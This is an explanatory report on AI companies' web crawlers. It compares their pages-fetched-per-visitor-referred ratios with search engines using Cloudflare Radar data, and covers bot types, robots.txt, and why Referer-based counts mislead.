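# AI crawler traffic on the web: pages fetched per visitor sent, compared with search engines, and the cost to site operators

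## How search engines and AI systems fetch web pages

Search engines and AI companies both collect web pages with crawlers, a type of automated program, or bot. Search engines crawl to build an index, which they use to direct people to websites. AI companies do this too, but they also crawl to gather text for training their models, and most of them send far fewer visitors to the sites they crawl. In May 2026, Google fetched about 5 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fetched 857. TechnologyChecker (2026) took both figures from Radar, the public statistics service of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Cloudflare calls the number of pages fetched per visitor sent the crawl-to-refer ratio, and the ratios for AI companies vary widely from month to month. Cloudflare also sells site owners tools to block crawlers,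 so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### One request, from client to log line

To request a page, a client, which can be a person's browser or a bot, sends the website a short message. The message contains the page's path and a set of headers, which are labelled lines of information. The User-Agent header contains the name the client gives itself, called its user agent. Chrome puts "Chrome" there and OpenAI's training crawler puts "GPTBot", but a client can put anything there, including another client's name. The Referer header (misspelled in the standard) contains the address of the page where a person clicked a link. It is optional, and a crawler working through a list of addresses usually leaves it out.

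On many sites, the request first reaches a content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare's, which is a network of servers that stores copies of websites' pages. If the CDN has a fresh copy of the page, it returns that copy without contacting the origin server, the site's own machine, which is called a cache hit. Otherwise, the request is a cache miss and goes to the origin server, which may have to query a database and assemble the page from parts. A miss therefore uses more of the site's computing resources than a hit, and misses are most likely on old pages that few people open. The CDN can also block a request before it reaches the origin server.

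The response starts with a status code. The code 200 means that the page follows, 403 that the server refuses the request, and 304 that the page has not changed since the client last fetched it. A 304 response saves bandwidth because it omits the page, but the server can send one only if the client's request includes the version tag or date of its earlier copy. Google's crawling system supports these checks, though Google says individual crawlers may or may not use them.

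Showing a page in full takes many requests. The browser first fetches the HTML file, then the images, scripts and other files it lists. Google's crawlers also load pages in full. Google puts the median mobile page at 2.3 megabytes and more than 60 files. The crawl-to-refer ratio counts only HTML pages, so a page with many pictures counts the same as a page of plain text.

Finally, the server writes a line in its log. Here are two imaginary lines from a recipe site, one for a crawler and one for a person who clicked a search result. Dots stand for omitted text.

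```
203.0.113.7 - - [12/Nov/2026:09:14:02 +0000] "GET /rye-bread HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 ... compatible; GPTBot/1.4; ..."

198.51.100.23 - - [12/Nov/2026:09:14:05 +0000] "GET /rye-bread HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "...www.google.com/" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ... Chrome/150.0.0.0 ..."
```

Each line holds, from left to right, the client's IP address, the time, the page, the status code, the number of bytes sent, the Referer and the user agent. Counts of crawler traffic start from the user agent. Because the user agent can be false, careful analysts also check the IP address against the ranges that crawler operators publish. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its bots. Google's crawlers run from many data centres at once, so one crawler can appear under several addresses. Google also offers the hostname behind each address as a further check. In May 2026, according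 to its *Changelog*, Google also documented Web Bot Auth, an experimental scheme in which a bot signs its requests cryptographically.

Byte counts and status codes help estimate cost, while the Referer helps count visitors. In the crawler's line the Referer is a bare hyphen, which means the field was empty, and in the other line it shows that the reader came from Google. The second line records a referral, a human visit that arrives by a link from another service and leaves a trace of where it came from. Many real visits leave no such trace. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, notes that visits from phone and desktop apps often lack the header, and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) found that links in ChatGPT had stopped passing it. A person who arrives that way looks the same in the log as one who typed in the address.

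The choice of log also affects the request count. A CDN logs the requests it answers from its cache, but these never reach the origin server, so a site owner who reads only the origin's log will miss them.

### The kinds of crawler

Four kinds of crawler matter for the traffic figures:

- A training crawler collects pages to train AI models.
- A search crawler builds an index from which a search engine or an AI assistant answers later queries.
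- A user-triggered fetcher requests a page at once because a person asked an assistant something.
- A mixed-use crawler gathers pages that serve both search and AI training.

Cloudflare uses slightly different labels. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) lists them as Search, Training and Agent. "Agent" covers the fetchers behind chat assistants and AI systems that operate a browser for someone. The browser-operating systems can be hard to spot, since an assistant that drives a person's own copy of Chrome sends Chrome's usual user agent.

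OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, use separate bots for separate purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search features and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages needed to answer a user's question. A fourth bot, OAI-AdsBot, checks pages that advertisers submit. Anthropic similarly uses ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' questions, plus Claude-Agent for browsers that it hosts and Claude operates. For Perplexity, an AI search company, Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists PerplexityBot under search and Perplexity-User under assistants.

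If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the results for both model training and search. A log entry for OAI-SearchBot therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI used the page only for search.

Google, Microsoft and Apple rely on mixed-use crawlers. Lee and Becker name Googlebot, BingBot and Applebot as bots that collect pages for both search and AI training. Google offers site owners a partial way to separate the two uses through Google-Extended, a name they can put in robots.txt, the file of instructions for crawlers. Google explains in its list of crawlers that its existing crawlers do the fetching, so no requests arrive under that name. Google-Extended only controls how Google uses the pages afterwards. A site that disallows it keeps its pages out of the training of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and stays in Google Search.

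AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search, use the same Googlebot fetch as the ordinary links, and PPC Land notes that Google-Extended does not stop this. Chowdhury's claim that a site cannot refuse Googlebot's AI use if it wants to be visible on Google is too strong for the training of Gemini but closer to the truth for AI Overviews. In June 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's competition regulator had ordered Google to let publishers leave AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, and that Google would offer the controls worldwide.

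Google also lists user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, which AI agents on its servers use to browse and act for a person, and a fetcher for the research tool NotebookLM. Google renamed the NotebookLM fetcher Google-GeminiNotebook in July 2026. State of the Bots' *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* names two of Meta's bots, Meta-ExternalAgent and FacebookExternalHit. Meta-ExternalAgent collects pages for AI training, among other uses. FacebookExternalHit makes previews of links that people share, so it falls outside all four kinds.

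| Operator | Training | Search | User-triggered | Mixed-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User, Claude-Agent | |
| Perplexity | | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | |
| Google | | | Google-Agent, Google-GeminiNotebook | Googlebot |
| Microsoft | | | | Bingbot |
| Apple | | | | Applebot |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | | | |

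### Access in return for visitors

Websites earn money when readers see or click ads, buy something through an affiliate link, for which the shop pays a commission, or subscribe. A crawler does none of these things, but it uses bandwidth and server time like any other client.

Sites let search engines crawl them because the search engines sent them visitors in return. No protocol ever specified this exchange. Chowdhury calls it an unwritten bargain, and Lee and Becker say it held for 30 years. In *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, legal scholars Chang and He (2025) argue that it can amount to a contract, since a site that opens itself to a search engine in effect receives advertising in return. They concede that only litigation could settle the point.

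In May 2026, Google sent sites about 2,000 visitors for every 10,000 pages it fetched, while OpenAI sent about 12. Both figures are averages across Cloudflare's network, and a single site can do much better or worse.

Google sent 87.63% of the search referrals that Radar observed in May 2026, according to TechnologyChecker, and Bing, in second place, sent 3.45%. Few sites that depend on search traffic can therefore risk blocking Googlebot, even if Google also uses their pages for other purposes.

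### Why training sends no visitors

The difference between the kinds of crawler comes down to what happens to a page's address after the fetch.

A search crawler stores each page's text with its address. When someone types a query, the search engine finds matching pages in its index and shows links to them, which the person may click. The crawler also revisits pages to keep the index current. Google may recrawl the front page of a news site every few minutes and wait a month before returning to a page that has not changed in years. Some of the fetches counted in Google's 5:1 ratio of pages fetched to visitors sent are repeat visits.

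The path from fetching a page to sending it a visitor is even shorter with a user-triggered fetcher. When a person asks a question, the assistant fetches a few pages to answer it and can link to them in the reply, though the person may be satisfied with the answer and never click.

Training fetches produce no referral "by design", as Chowdhury puts it. The developer strips the page down to its text and adds it to a very large collection, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts that text better. Those numbers contain no record of which page the model learned something from, so when it later answers from what it has learned, it has no source address to provide. It may happen to mention a site by name, and a reader may look for it, but that visit would not count as a referral from the AI company.

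The crawl-to-refer ratio divides the pages fetched by all of a company's crawlers by all the visitors the company refers. A company that crawls heavily for training will therefore have a high ratio even if its search product sends visitors at a decent rate. It could lower the ratio by crawling less for training, without sending sites any more visitors.

### What robots.txt is

Site owners state their wishes about crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when a growing number of bots was straining web servers. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues voluntary technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309.

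A crawler that follows the standard fetches this file first and looks for the rules under its own name. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. An owner can also name individual folders, and the rule with the longer matching path applies if two rules conflict. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in the file.

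Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The server does not check requests against the file, so a bot that never reads it still gets the page. Chang and He note that Google and Bing built the convention into their crawlers, while smaller or malicious bots often disregard it. Operators' policies also differ for fetchers that act on a user's request. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, on the grounds that a person asked for the page. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, whereas Anthropic lets sites use the file to block Claude-User.

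The format also has no way to specify a purpose, a limit that mixed-use crawlers have made more pressing. Each rule applies only to a named bot and a path. A site owner who wants to permit indexing but refuse training can do so only if the crawler's operator provides a separate name for each use, and must write separate rules for every operator.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a common way around this. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the draft specification, which puts a purpose where the bot's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

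```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines refuse AI training on the whole site except for the press kit. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to in early 2027. OpenAI has promised to do so in "the coming months". Anthropic says it has begun to recognise the signal and is extending this across its services, though a rule that names ClaudeBot will still take priority. At Google, the signal will also keep a site's pages from being used as sources for Gemini's answers, without affecting search rankings. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary, and the company has asked other AI providers to join.

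## Network-wide counts of pages crawled per visitor referred

Most published crawl-to-refer ratios come from Cloudflare Radar, which has reported them since 1 July 2025. In October 2026, Perplexity fetched 4,049 pages for every visitor it sent, the highest ratio of any company that sent visitors. OpenAI fetched 782 and Anthropic 484. Microsoft, which runs Bing, fetched 39, Google 3.8 and the search engine DuckDuckGo 3.0. Radar counted no visitors from Mistral, a French AI company. SEOmator downloaded these figures through Radar's API.

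Perplexity now has the highest ratio, but Anthropic had by far the highest throughout 2025. In January of that year, Anthropic fetched almost 287,000 pages for each visitor it referred.

### Radar's formula

Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, the Cloudflare post that introduced the metric, define it as follows:

```
                        HTML responses to all of the platform's user agents
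crawl-to-refer ratio = -----------------------------------------------------
                        HTML requests whose Referer names the platform
```

The numerator counts requests from every bot Cloudflare associates with the platform, whatever the bot's purpose, if the response had the content type text/html. The denominator counts requests for HTML pages whose Referer header contains one of the platform's hostnames, such as chatgpt.com or claude.ai. Google's hostnames include its national sites, such as google.es.

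Cloudflare then expresses the result as pages fetched per visitor sent. If a company's bots fetched 12,000 pages and its services sent 30 visitors, the ratio is 400:1. A ratio below 1 means the company sent more visitors than it fetched pages.

Cloudflare leaves out all referral traffic from Google's own network (AS15169) because Chrome sometimes prefetches pages, loading them before the user clicks, and the user may never open them. Including this traffic would make Google's ratio look lower. The count also misses visits from AI companies' apps, which generally send no Referer header, so Belson and Rhea say the published ratios may be too high, by an unknown amount.

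Radar covers only the sites behind Cloudflare, about a fifth of the web. Cloudflare's annual review (2025) reported an average of more than 81 million requests per second, across data centres in 330 cities. The sample is not random. TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) describes it as tilted towards Western traffic, online shops, media and software companies, so the figures for Baidu, the Chinese search engine, deserve less trust than those for Google. Radar also adds up the requests to all sites before calculating the ratio, which gives heavily crawled sites more influence on the result.

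Radar publishes the ratio without the crawl and referral counts used to calculate it. To work out which count changed, a reader has to compare the ratio with Radar's data on each bot's share of crawler traffic and each platform's share of referrals. If a company's ratio and its share of crawling both double while its share of referrals stays the same, the likely cause is more crawling. This method is rough because a company's share also changes when other companies crawl more or less.

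### Ratios since January 2025

The first week that Cloudflare published was 19–26 June 2025. Anthropic's ratio was 70,900:1 and Mistral's was 0.1:1, which means Mistral sent ten visitors for every page it fetched. Google's ratio fell 19.4% from the week before because Googlebot began crawling less on 24 June, and the ratio for Yandex, the Russian search engine, rose more than 6% because its bot crawled more.

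Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) followed with monthly figures for January to July. All are pages fetched per visitor sent.

| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity | Microsoft | Yandex | Google | ByteDance | Baidu | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 286,930 | 1,217 | 54.6 | 38.5 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Feb | 271,748 | 1,775 | 55.3 | 44.2 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
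| Mar | 121,613 | 2,217 | 201.3 | 42.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Apr | 130,330 | 1,200 | 300.9 | 43.3 | 15.7 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| May | 114,313 | 996 | 199.1 | 45.1 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Jun | 71,283 | 1,656 | 200.6 | 42.0 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Jul | 38,066 | 1,091 | 194.8 | 40.7 | 21.4 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Other published figures for the same months differ, partly because they cover different dates. Search Engine Journal's *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers* (2026) cites another Cloudflare post that gives June 2025 ratios of 73,000:1 for Anthropic and 1,700:1 for OpenAI.

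According to Cloudflare's annual review, Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred ranged from about 25,000:1 to 100,000:1 in the second half of 2025. Perplexity's stayed below 200:1 from September. Google's fell to 3:1 in mid-July and then rose slowly.

The next table continues the series into 2026. October covers the 1st to the 30th.

| Platform | Jan 2026 | May | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
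|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 22 | 50 | 29,943 | no referrals | no referrals | no referrals |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 821 | 2,372 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 423 | 340 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 909 | 548 | 484 |
| Baidu | | | 11 | | 39 | 55 |
| Microsoft | | | 35 | | 39 | 39 |
| Yandex | | | 26 | | 30 | 15 |
| ByteDance | | | 8.6 | | 8.0 | 9.5 |
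| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| DuckDuckGo | | | 1.4 | | 2.6 | 3.0 |

These values are SEOmator's, except the July figures for Baidu, Microsoft, Yandex, ByteDance and DuckDuckGo, which are TechnologyChecker's minus 1. Radar lowered every 2026 ratio by exactly 1 in November, after TechnologyChecker had retrieved its data. The change is trivial for Anthropic, but it lowers TechnologyChecker's late May ratio for Google from 5:1 to about 4:1. TechnologyChecker's 857:1 for OpenAI covers only the week from 25 May to 1 June. OpenAI's ratio for the whole of May was 1,065:1.

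The correction may also explain a jump in DuckDuckGo's ratio in 2025. The ratio was below 1:1 for nine months, then rose to 1.5:1 in mid-October and stayed roughly there. Cloudflare's review gives no cause, but the jump is about the size of the later correction, so it may have been an error in Radar's figures rather than a change in DuckDuckGo's crawling.

SEOmator and TechnologyChecker both have products to promote, but they queried Radar separately, and their July 2026 figures agree to within about 2% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity. TechnologyChecker also found a higher ratio for Perplexity (1,083:1) than for Anthropic (988:1) or OpenAI (309:1) over the whole third quarter. The October figures come from SEOmator alone.

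### Anthropic

Anthropic's ratio fell by a factor of almost 600 between January 2025 and October 2026, and most of the fall came from referrals.

In early 2025 Claude sent websites hardly any visitors, so small changes in referrals caused large swings in its ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred, which at times reached 500,000:1. In March 2025 Anthropic added web search to Claude for paying users in the United States, which put clickable links in its answers, and by May the feature was open to everyone. From January to July the ratio fell to less than a seventh of its starting level, even though ClaudeBot's crawling roughly doubled in the first half of the year. Together, these figures imply that referrals grew about fifteenfold.

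Anthropic told reporters in September 2025 that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that web search was sending a rapidly growing number of visitors, according to Dataconomy (2025). In Radar's data, ClaudeBot crawled less in the second half of 2025, which by itself should have lowered the ratio, but the ratio was 47,778:1 in January 2026, higher than in July 2025.

The ratio fell steeply after May 2026, dropping by a factor of 27 by October. Over the same period, claude.ai's share of all referrals rose by a factor of 25, from 0.016% to 0.40%, so more referrals can account for nearly all of the change. ClaudeBot's crawling fluctuated during these months. Its share of all crawler requests fell from 19.5% in July to 11.8% in October, so less crawling contributed to the last part of the decline.

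### Perplexity and Mistral

Perplexity's ratio rose because it crawled more. The ratio first rose in spring 2025, briefly passing 700:1, when PerplexityBot's traffic jumped between mid-March and April. A much larger rise came between June and October 2026, when the ratio went from about 206:1 to 4,049:1, nearly twentyfold. Over the same months, PerplexityBot's share of requests from AI bots grew about fourteenfold, from 0.18% to 2.57%. Increased crawling accounts for most of the second rise, and referrals didn't increase as much.

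PerplexityBot had been a very small crawler before this. In October and November 2025 it reached 0.06% of the pages in a Cloudflare sample, compared with 11.6% for Googlebot, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. Even after its growth, it made about a fifth as many requests as ClaudeBot in October 2026. Perplexity sends sites the fewest visitors per page fetched, but ClaudeBot puts more load on most servers.

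Mistral's ratio is more extreme but less meaningful, because Mistral refers so few visitors. Its fetcher, MistralAI-User, went from 0.004% of AI-bot requests in June 2026 to 0.78% in September, then fell back to 0.37% in October. Mistral had never sent many visitors, and Radar counted none from August, so the ratio has had no finite value since then. TechnologyChecker leaves Mistral out of its ranking because, with so few referrals, a handful of clicks can change the ratio enormously. The growth in crawling is real, but a figure like July's 29,943:1 shouldn't be compared with Perplexity's.

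### OpenAI

OpenAI's ratio fluctuated in 2025 because GPTBot crawled erratically. The ratio peaked at 3,700:1 in March, and in June GPTBot alternated between heavy crawling and almost none. Cloudflare suggests that steadier crawling and wider use of ChatGPT's search features may have lowered the ratio afterwards.

OpenAI's low of 255:1 in July 2026 is probably an underestimate. ChatGPT's share of referrals that month was 0.913%, more than double June's, but most of the increase came from 9 to 16 July, when its daily share averaged 2.19%, compared with 0.42% during the rest of the month. TechnologyChecker found a similar burst in referrals from Bing's Chinese site at nearly the same time and doubts that people's behaviour changed so abruptly on two unrelated services.

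October's rise to 782:1 is more clearly explained by the missing Referer header on ChatGPT's links. SEOmator could see the change on its own site because ChatGPT also tags the addresses it links to. In the week of 13 September, 149 of 274 tagged visits carried the header, but in the week of 18 October only 3 of 601 did. OpenAI's weekly ratio on Radar climbed from 361:1 to 1,995:1 as the headers disappeared. OpenAI also started using a new bot, "ChatGPT agent", in late September, but the ratio barely moved in the week it appeared.

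The missing headers matter for the comparison with Anthropic. ChatGPT's measured share of referrals fell from 0.41% in September to 0.17% in October. If it had stayed at 0.41%, OpenAI's ratio for October would have been roughly 320:1, well below Anthropic's 484:1. OpenAI's ratio was also lower in September, at 340:1 compared with Anthropic's 548:1. So Anthropic has not clearly overtaken OpenAI in visitors sent per page fetched, although it has closed most of a gap that was once more than two-hundredfold. The missing headers do not affect Perplexity's position, because its ratio was already seven times OpenAI's in September.

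Meta-ExternalAgent has no ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred because, according to SEOmator, Meta has no product that sends visitors to the sites it crawls. The crawler made 11.2% of AI-bot requests in October 2026, slightly fewer than ClaudeBot.

### Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo as a baseline

According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told CNBC on 21 May 2025 that ten years earlier Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent. He said the figure had risen to six by late 2024 and fifteen by spring 2025. OpenAI's, he said, had gone from about 250 pages per visitor to about 1,500 in six months.

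Radar's series only partly supports Prince's account. Its Google ratio for May 2025 was 16.7:1, close to his figure of 15:1. But the ratio had been 3.8:1 in January, lower than the figure Prince gave for late 2024, and by July it had fallen back to 5.4:1. The high ratio in May was mostly due to a surge that lasted a few months, rather than the latest stage of a ten-year decline. Radar's OpenAI ratio for May 2025 was 996:1, lower than Prince's. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has never publicly reconciled the two sets of figures.

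The surge came mainly from increased crawling. Googlebot made just under 2.5% of all HTML requests on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025 and 11% at its peak in late April. Referrals changed much less. Google sent 15% fewer visitors in April than in January to a group of news sites that Cloudflare followed. Cloudflare links that decline to the spread of AI Overviews because the two coincided and because studies by the Pew Research Center and Authoritas, a search analytics company, had suggested the same connection.

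The oldest figure, two pages per visitor, is the hardest to check. Belson and Rhea similarly say that older search crawlers scanned a site's content a couple of times or less per visitor, but they also work for Cloudflare and give no data. TechnologyChecker disagrees, claiming that Google's ratio has held roughly steady for a decade, but it offers no older data either. If Prince is right, Google now fetches about twice as many pages per visitor as it did in 2015.

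In 2026 Google's ratio has stayed between 3.73:1 and 4.31:1, even as AI Overviews spread to most results pages in the United States. This is some evidence that Google has not started sending far fewer visitors per page crawled. The number of visitors could still have fallen, because the ratio would also hold steady if crawling and referrals fell at the same rate.

Microsoft's ratio, which covers both Bing and its Copilot assistant, was between 38.5:1 and 45.1:1 in the first seven months of 2025 and 39:1 in October 2026, about ten times Google's. Bing's small audience explains most of the difference. In October 2026 Bingbot made a little over a third as many requests as Googlebot, but Bing sent only 3% as many visitors as Google. Any search engine has to crawl a large part of the web to be useful, so one with few users tends to have a high ratio.

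Microsoft's ratio also follows a weekly cycle, which Cloudflare calls unexpected, with a low on Thursdays and a high on Sundays. Office use is a plausible reason, since Bing gets much of its traffic from Windows computers and Bingbot can keep crawling when people leave work for the weekend.

DuckDuckGo has long taken most of its ordinary links from Bing, so it avoids much of the crawling. Its ratio was 0.3:1 in July 2025, or about three visitors for each page fetched. The ratio had risen to 3.0:1 by October 2026 but was still the lowest of any platform Radar lists. Baidu's ratio, once nearly as low, reached 55:1. Its recent rise was mostly due to fewer referrals. The Baidu mobile site's share of all referrals fell by about 70% between August and October.

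The gap between AI companies and search engines depends on which search engine is used as the baseline. In October 2026 Anthropic fetched about 130 times as many pages per visitor referred as Google, and 12 times as many as Microsoft. In July 2025 it fetched about 7,000 times as many as Google and more than 900 times as many as Microsoft.

### Differences between industries

Radar can also calculate the ratio for sites in one industry. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) gives an example from the first week of August 2025:

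| Sites | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | nearly 50,000 | 887 | 118 |
| Computers and electronics | 8,800 | 402 | 88 |
| News and publications | 2,500 | 152 | 33 |

Anthropic fetched about a twentieth as many pages per visitor from news sites as from sites in general, OpenAI about a sixth and Perplexity a little over a quarter. Computing sites had ratios between those of news sites and the overall average. That average is weighted by each industry's referrals, so some other industries must have had ratios above it.

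Cloudflare doesn't say whether news sites had fewer crawls or more referrals. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, made 14.9% of the AI-bot requests to news sites, close to GPTBot's 17.4%. Cloudflare infers that many people were asking ChatGPT about current events, and some of them may have clicked through to the sites, which would have added referrals.

A service with a low ratio can still send few visitors. In the third quarter of 2026, ChatGPT sent only 0.09% of referrals to news sites, while Google sent 93.42%. ChatGPT's share was higher for professional services firms, such as law and accounting practices, at 0.84%. An AI assistant was a sizeable source of visitors in only one industry, computers and electronics, where Claude sent 3.67% of referrals, more than DuckDuckGo and slightly less than Bing, which sent 4.08%.

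## What the crawl-to-refer ratio measures and where it misleads

In a September 2026 article in Search Engine Journal, Duane Forrester, who sells tools for measuring how companies appear in AI answers, compared seven published values of Anthropic's crawl-to-refer ratio: 70,900, 38,000, 23,951, 11,122, 10,300, 4,580 and 2,237 pages fetched per visitor sent. All seven appeared within about 13 months, and every publisher credited Cloudflare. Forrester says most of the publishers were summarising in good faith, but details such as the dates got lost as one article copied another.

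### How one ratio gets seven values

Most of the spread probably comes from when each ratio was measured. The four lowest values on Forrester's list lie between Radar's monthly ratios for May and July 2026, so each could be correct for some week in early summer. Forrester doesn't name the analyses he used, so this is only a guess.

Forrester says two of the seven ratios are labeled as covering the same month but differ by a factor of about 17. The only two that far apart are 38,000 and 2,237. The first is Radar's ratio for July 2025 and the second is close to its ratio for July 2026, so someone may have dropped the year.

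PPC Land made a similar mistake when it reported that Cloudflare observed a range of 118:1 to nearly 50,000:1 in July 2026. *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, the Cloudflare post by Lee and Payne that contains the range, dates it to around July 2025. The two ends match Radar's ratios for Perplexity and Anthropic in the first week of August 2025.

The ratio also depends on the length of the period measured. OpenAI's weekly ratio at the end of October 2026 was more than twice its ratio for the whole month. Averaging weekly ratios doesn't give the ratio for a longer period. Suppose a bot fetches 1,000 pages a week, and its company sends ten visitors in the first week and one in the second. The weekly ratios are 100:1 and 1,000:1, which average 550:1, but the ratio for the fortnight is 2,000 pages to 11 visitors, or about 182:1.

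The third cause is the choice of websites. Forrester mentions an analyst who calculated the ratio for Cloudflare's network and for a smaller commercial panel over the same period, and found that one platform's ratio differed by a factor of about two between the two. Individual sites can differ much more. On Cloudflare's network in October 2026, Claude sent more than twice as many counted referrals as ChatGPT, while SEOmator's own website received about 87 times as many visits from ChatGPT as from Claude. Part of that contrast comes from how the two counts identify ChatGPT visits, and part from SEOmator's audience.

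The gap between Radar's ratios and the figures Matthew Prince gave on television is harder to explain. PPC Land reports only rough dates for Prince's figures and no method, and his older figures predate Radar's published series. His higher figure for OpenAI could come from a longer period that included the March 2025 peak.

Çelebi (2025), in *Cloudflare tracks Anthropic's Claude crawl-to-refer ratio*, cites a third set of figures, from Cloudflare, that puts Google at 3.3:1 in January 2025, 18:1 in April and 9:1 in July. Radar's ratios for those months were 3.8:1, 22.5:1 and 5.4:1. The differences could come from a different choice of weeks, because Google's ratio was changing quickly that spring and summer.

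### Visits that leave no trace

Apps can send visits without a Referer header, and a web page can also suppress the header by marking a link "noreferrer". Ahrefs' *AI Assistants Are Breaking Web Analytics and Hurting Their Future* describes tests that found this mark on one type of ChatGPT link, but not on the same type of link in a free account. ChatGPT's lists of links and its source links passed the header normally.

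Some links also carry a UTM tag, a label in the address such as "utm_source=chatgpt.com". The tag reaches the website even when the header does not, because it is part of the address the browser requests. Analytics companies increasingly rely on these tags, but Radar's ratio still depends on the header. Piano's *Why is ChatGPT not accurately detected as a source* explains that the company's software used only the header until 5 August 2026, when it began to check tags as well.

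Estimates of how many visits lack the header vary widely. Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)* (2026) cites a study by Loamly, another analytics company, in which 70.6% of visits from AI services (14,413 of 20,428) arrived without it. If the same share of a company's referrals lacked the header, the ratio Radar publishes for that company would be 3.4 times the true ratio.

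However, the correction would differ between companies. SearchPilot's *AI traffic source reference*, which also uses Loamly's data, reports that the header is missing from about 30% of visits from Perplexity's app and 70–91% of visits from the ChatGPT and Gemini mobile apps. For app visits alone, the ratio would be about 1.4 times too high if 30% of visits lacked the header and 11 times too high if 91% did.

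The correction can also change from one month to the next, as it did for ChatGPT in October 2026. From about 8 October, links in the text of ChatGPT's answers carried neither a header nor a tag. *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an analysis by Adobe's Cedric Huesler of about 500 pages that had been getting at least 5% of their visits from ChatGPT. From 9 to 13 October, those pages lost 31,000 identifiable ChatGPT visits a day compared with the week before. They gained 26,000 "direct" visits a day, those with no known source. Most of the missing ChatGPT visits therefore seem to have been counted as direct.

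*ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* (Southern, 2026) reports that other analysts also blamed the untagged links. According to Clickport, an Adobe analyst said OpenAI had confirmed to him on 14 October that the missing tags were a bug, and a fix began rolling out the next day.

The fix restored the tag but mostly not the header. On websites using Clickport, 33.1% of identifiable ChatGPT visits had the header in the two weeks before the bug, and only 4.8% had it from 16 to 21 October. On those sites, a ratio based on the header would have been about 3 times its true value before the bug and 21 times after it, even if ChatGPT had sent the same number of visitors throughout. Clickport's sample is small and one website dominates it, but SEOmator's logs show the same loss of headers.

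Referrals can also rise suddenly. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* dates one jump to 7 May 2026 and shows traffic staying at the new level for at least two weeks. A jump like this lowers OpenAI's ratio even if its bots fetch the same number of pages.

### Fetches counted and missed

Forrester objects that a fetch count combining all of a company's bots describes neither the training crawler nor the user-triggered fetcher. A site owner who relies on it to stop a training crawler, which never leads to a citation, might block a fetcher that could have. Combining the bots also makes comparisons with Google less reliable, because Googlebot serves both search and AI.

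Training accounted for roughly 80% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025, according to PPC Land, with search at 18% and fetches for users at 2%. If those shares applied to a single company, leaving out training would cut its crawl-to-refer ratio by about 80%.

The ratio also counts repeat requests for the same page. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has argued that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Belson and Rhea's definition doesn't restrict the status code either, so a refusal sent as an HTML page seems to count as a fetch. That could matter a good deal, since SEOmator found that 38.9% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in October 2026 got a 4xx response, a category that includes refusals and missing pages.

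The ratio misses other fetches entirely. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler that identified itself as an ordinary browser. An AI company can also get pages through another company's crawler, and those fetches don't appear in its own ratio. Parallel Web Systems, for example, sells access to web pages through an API. Its crawler, ShapBot, made 4.6% of all crawler requests in October 2026, about two-thirds as many as GPTBot.

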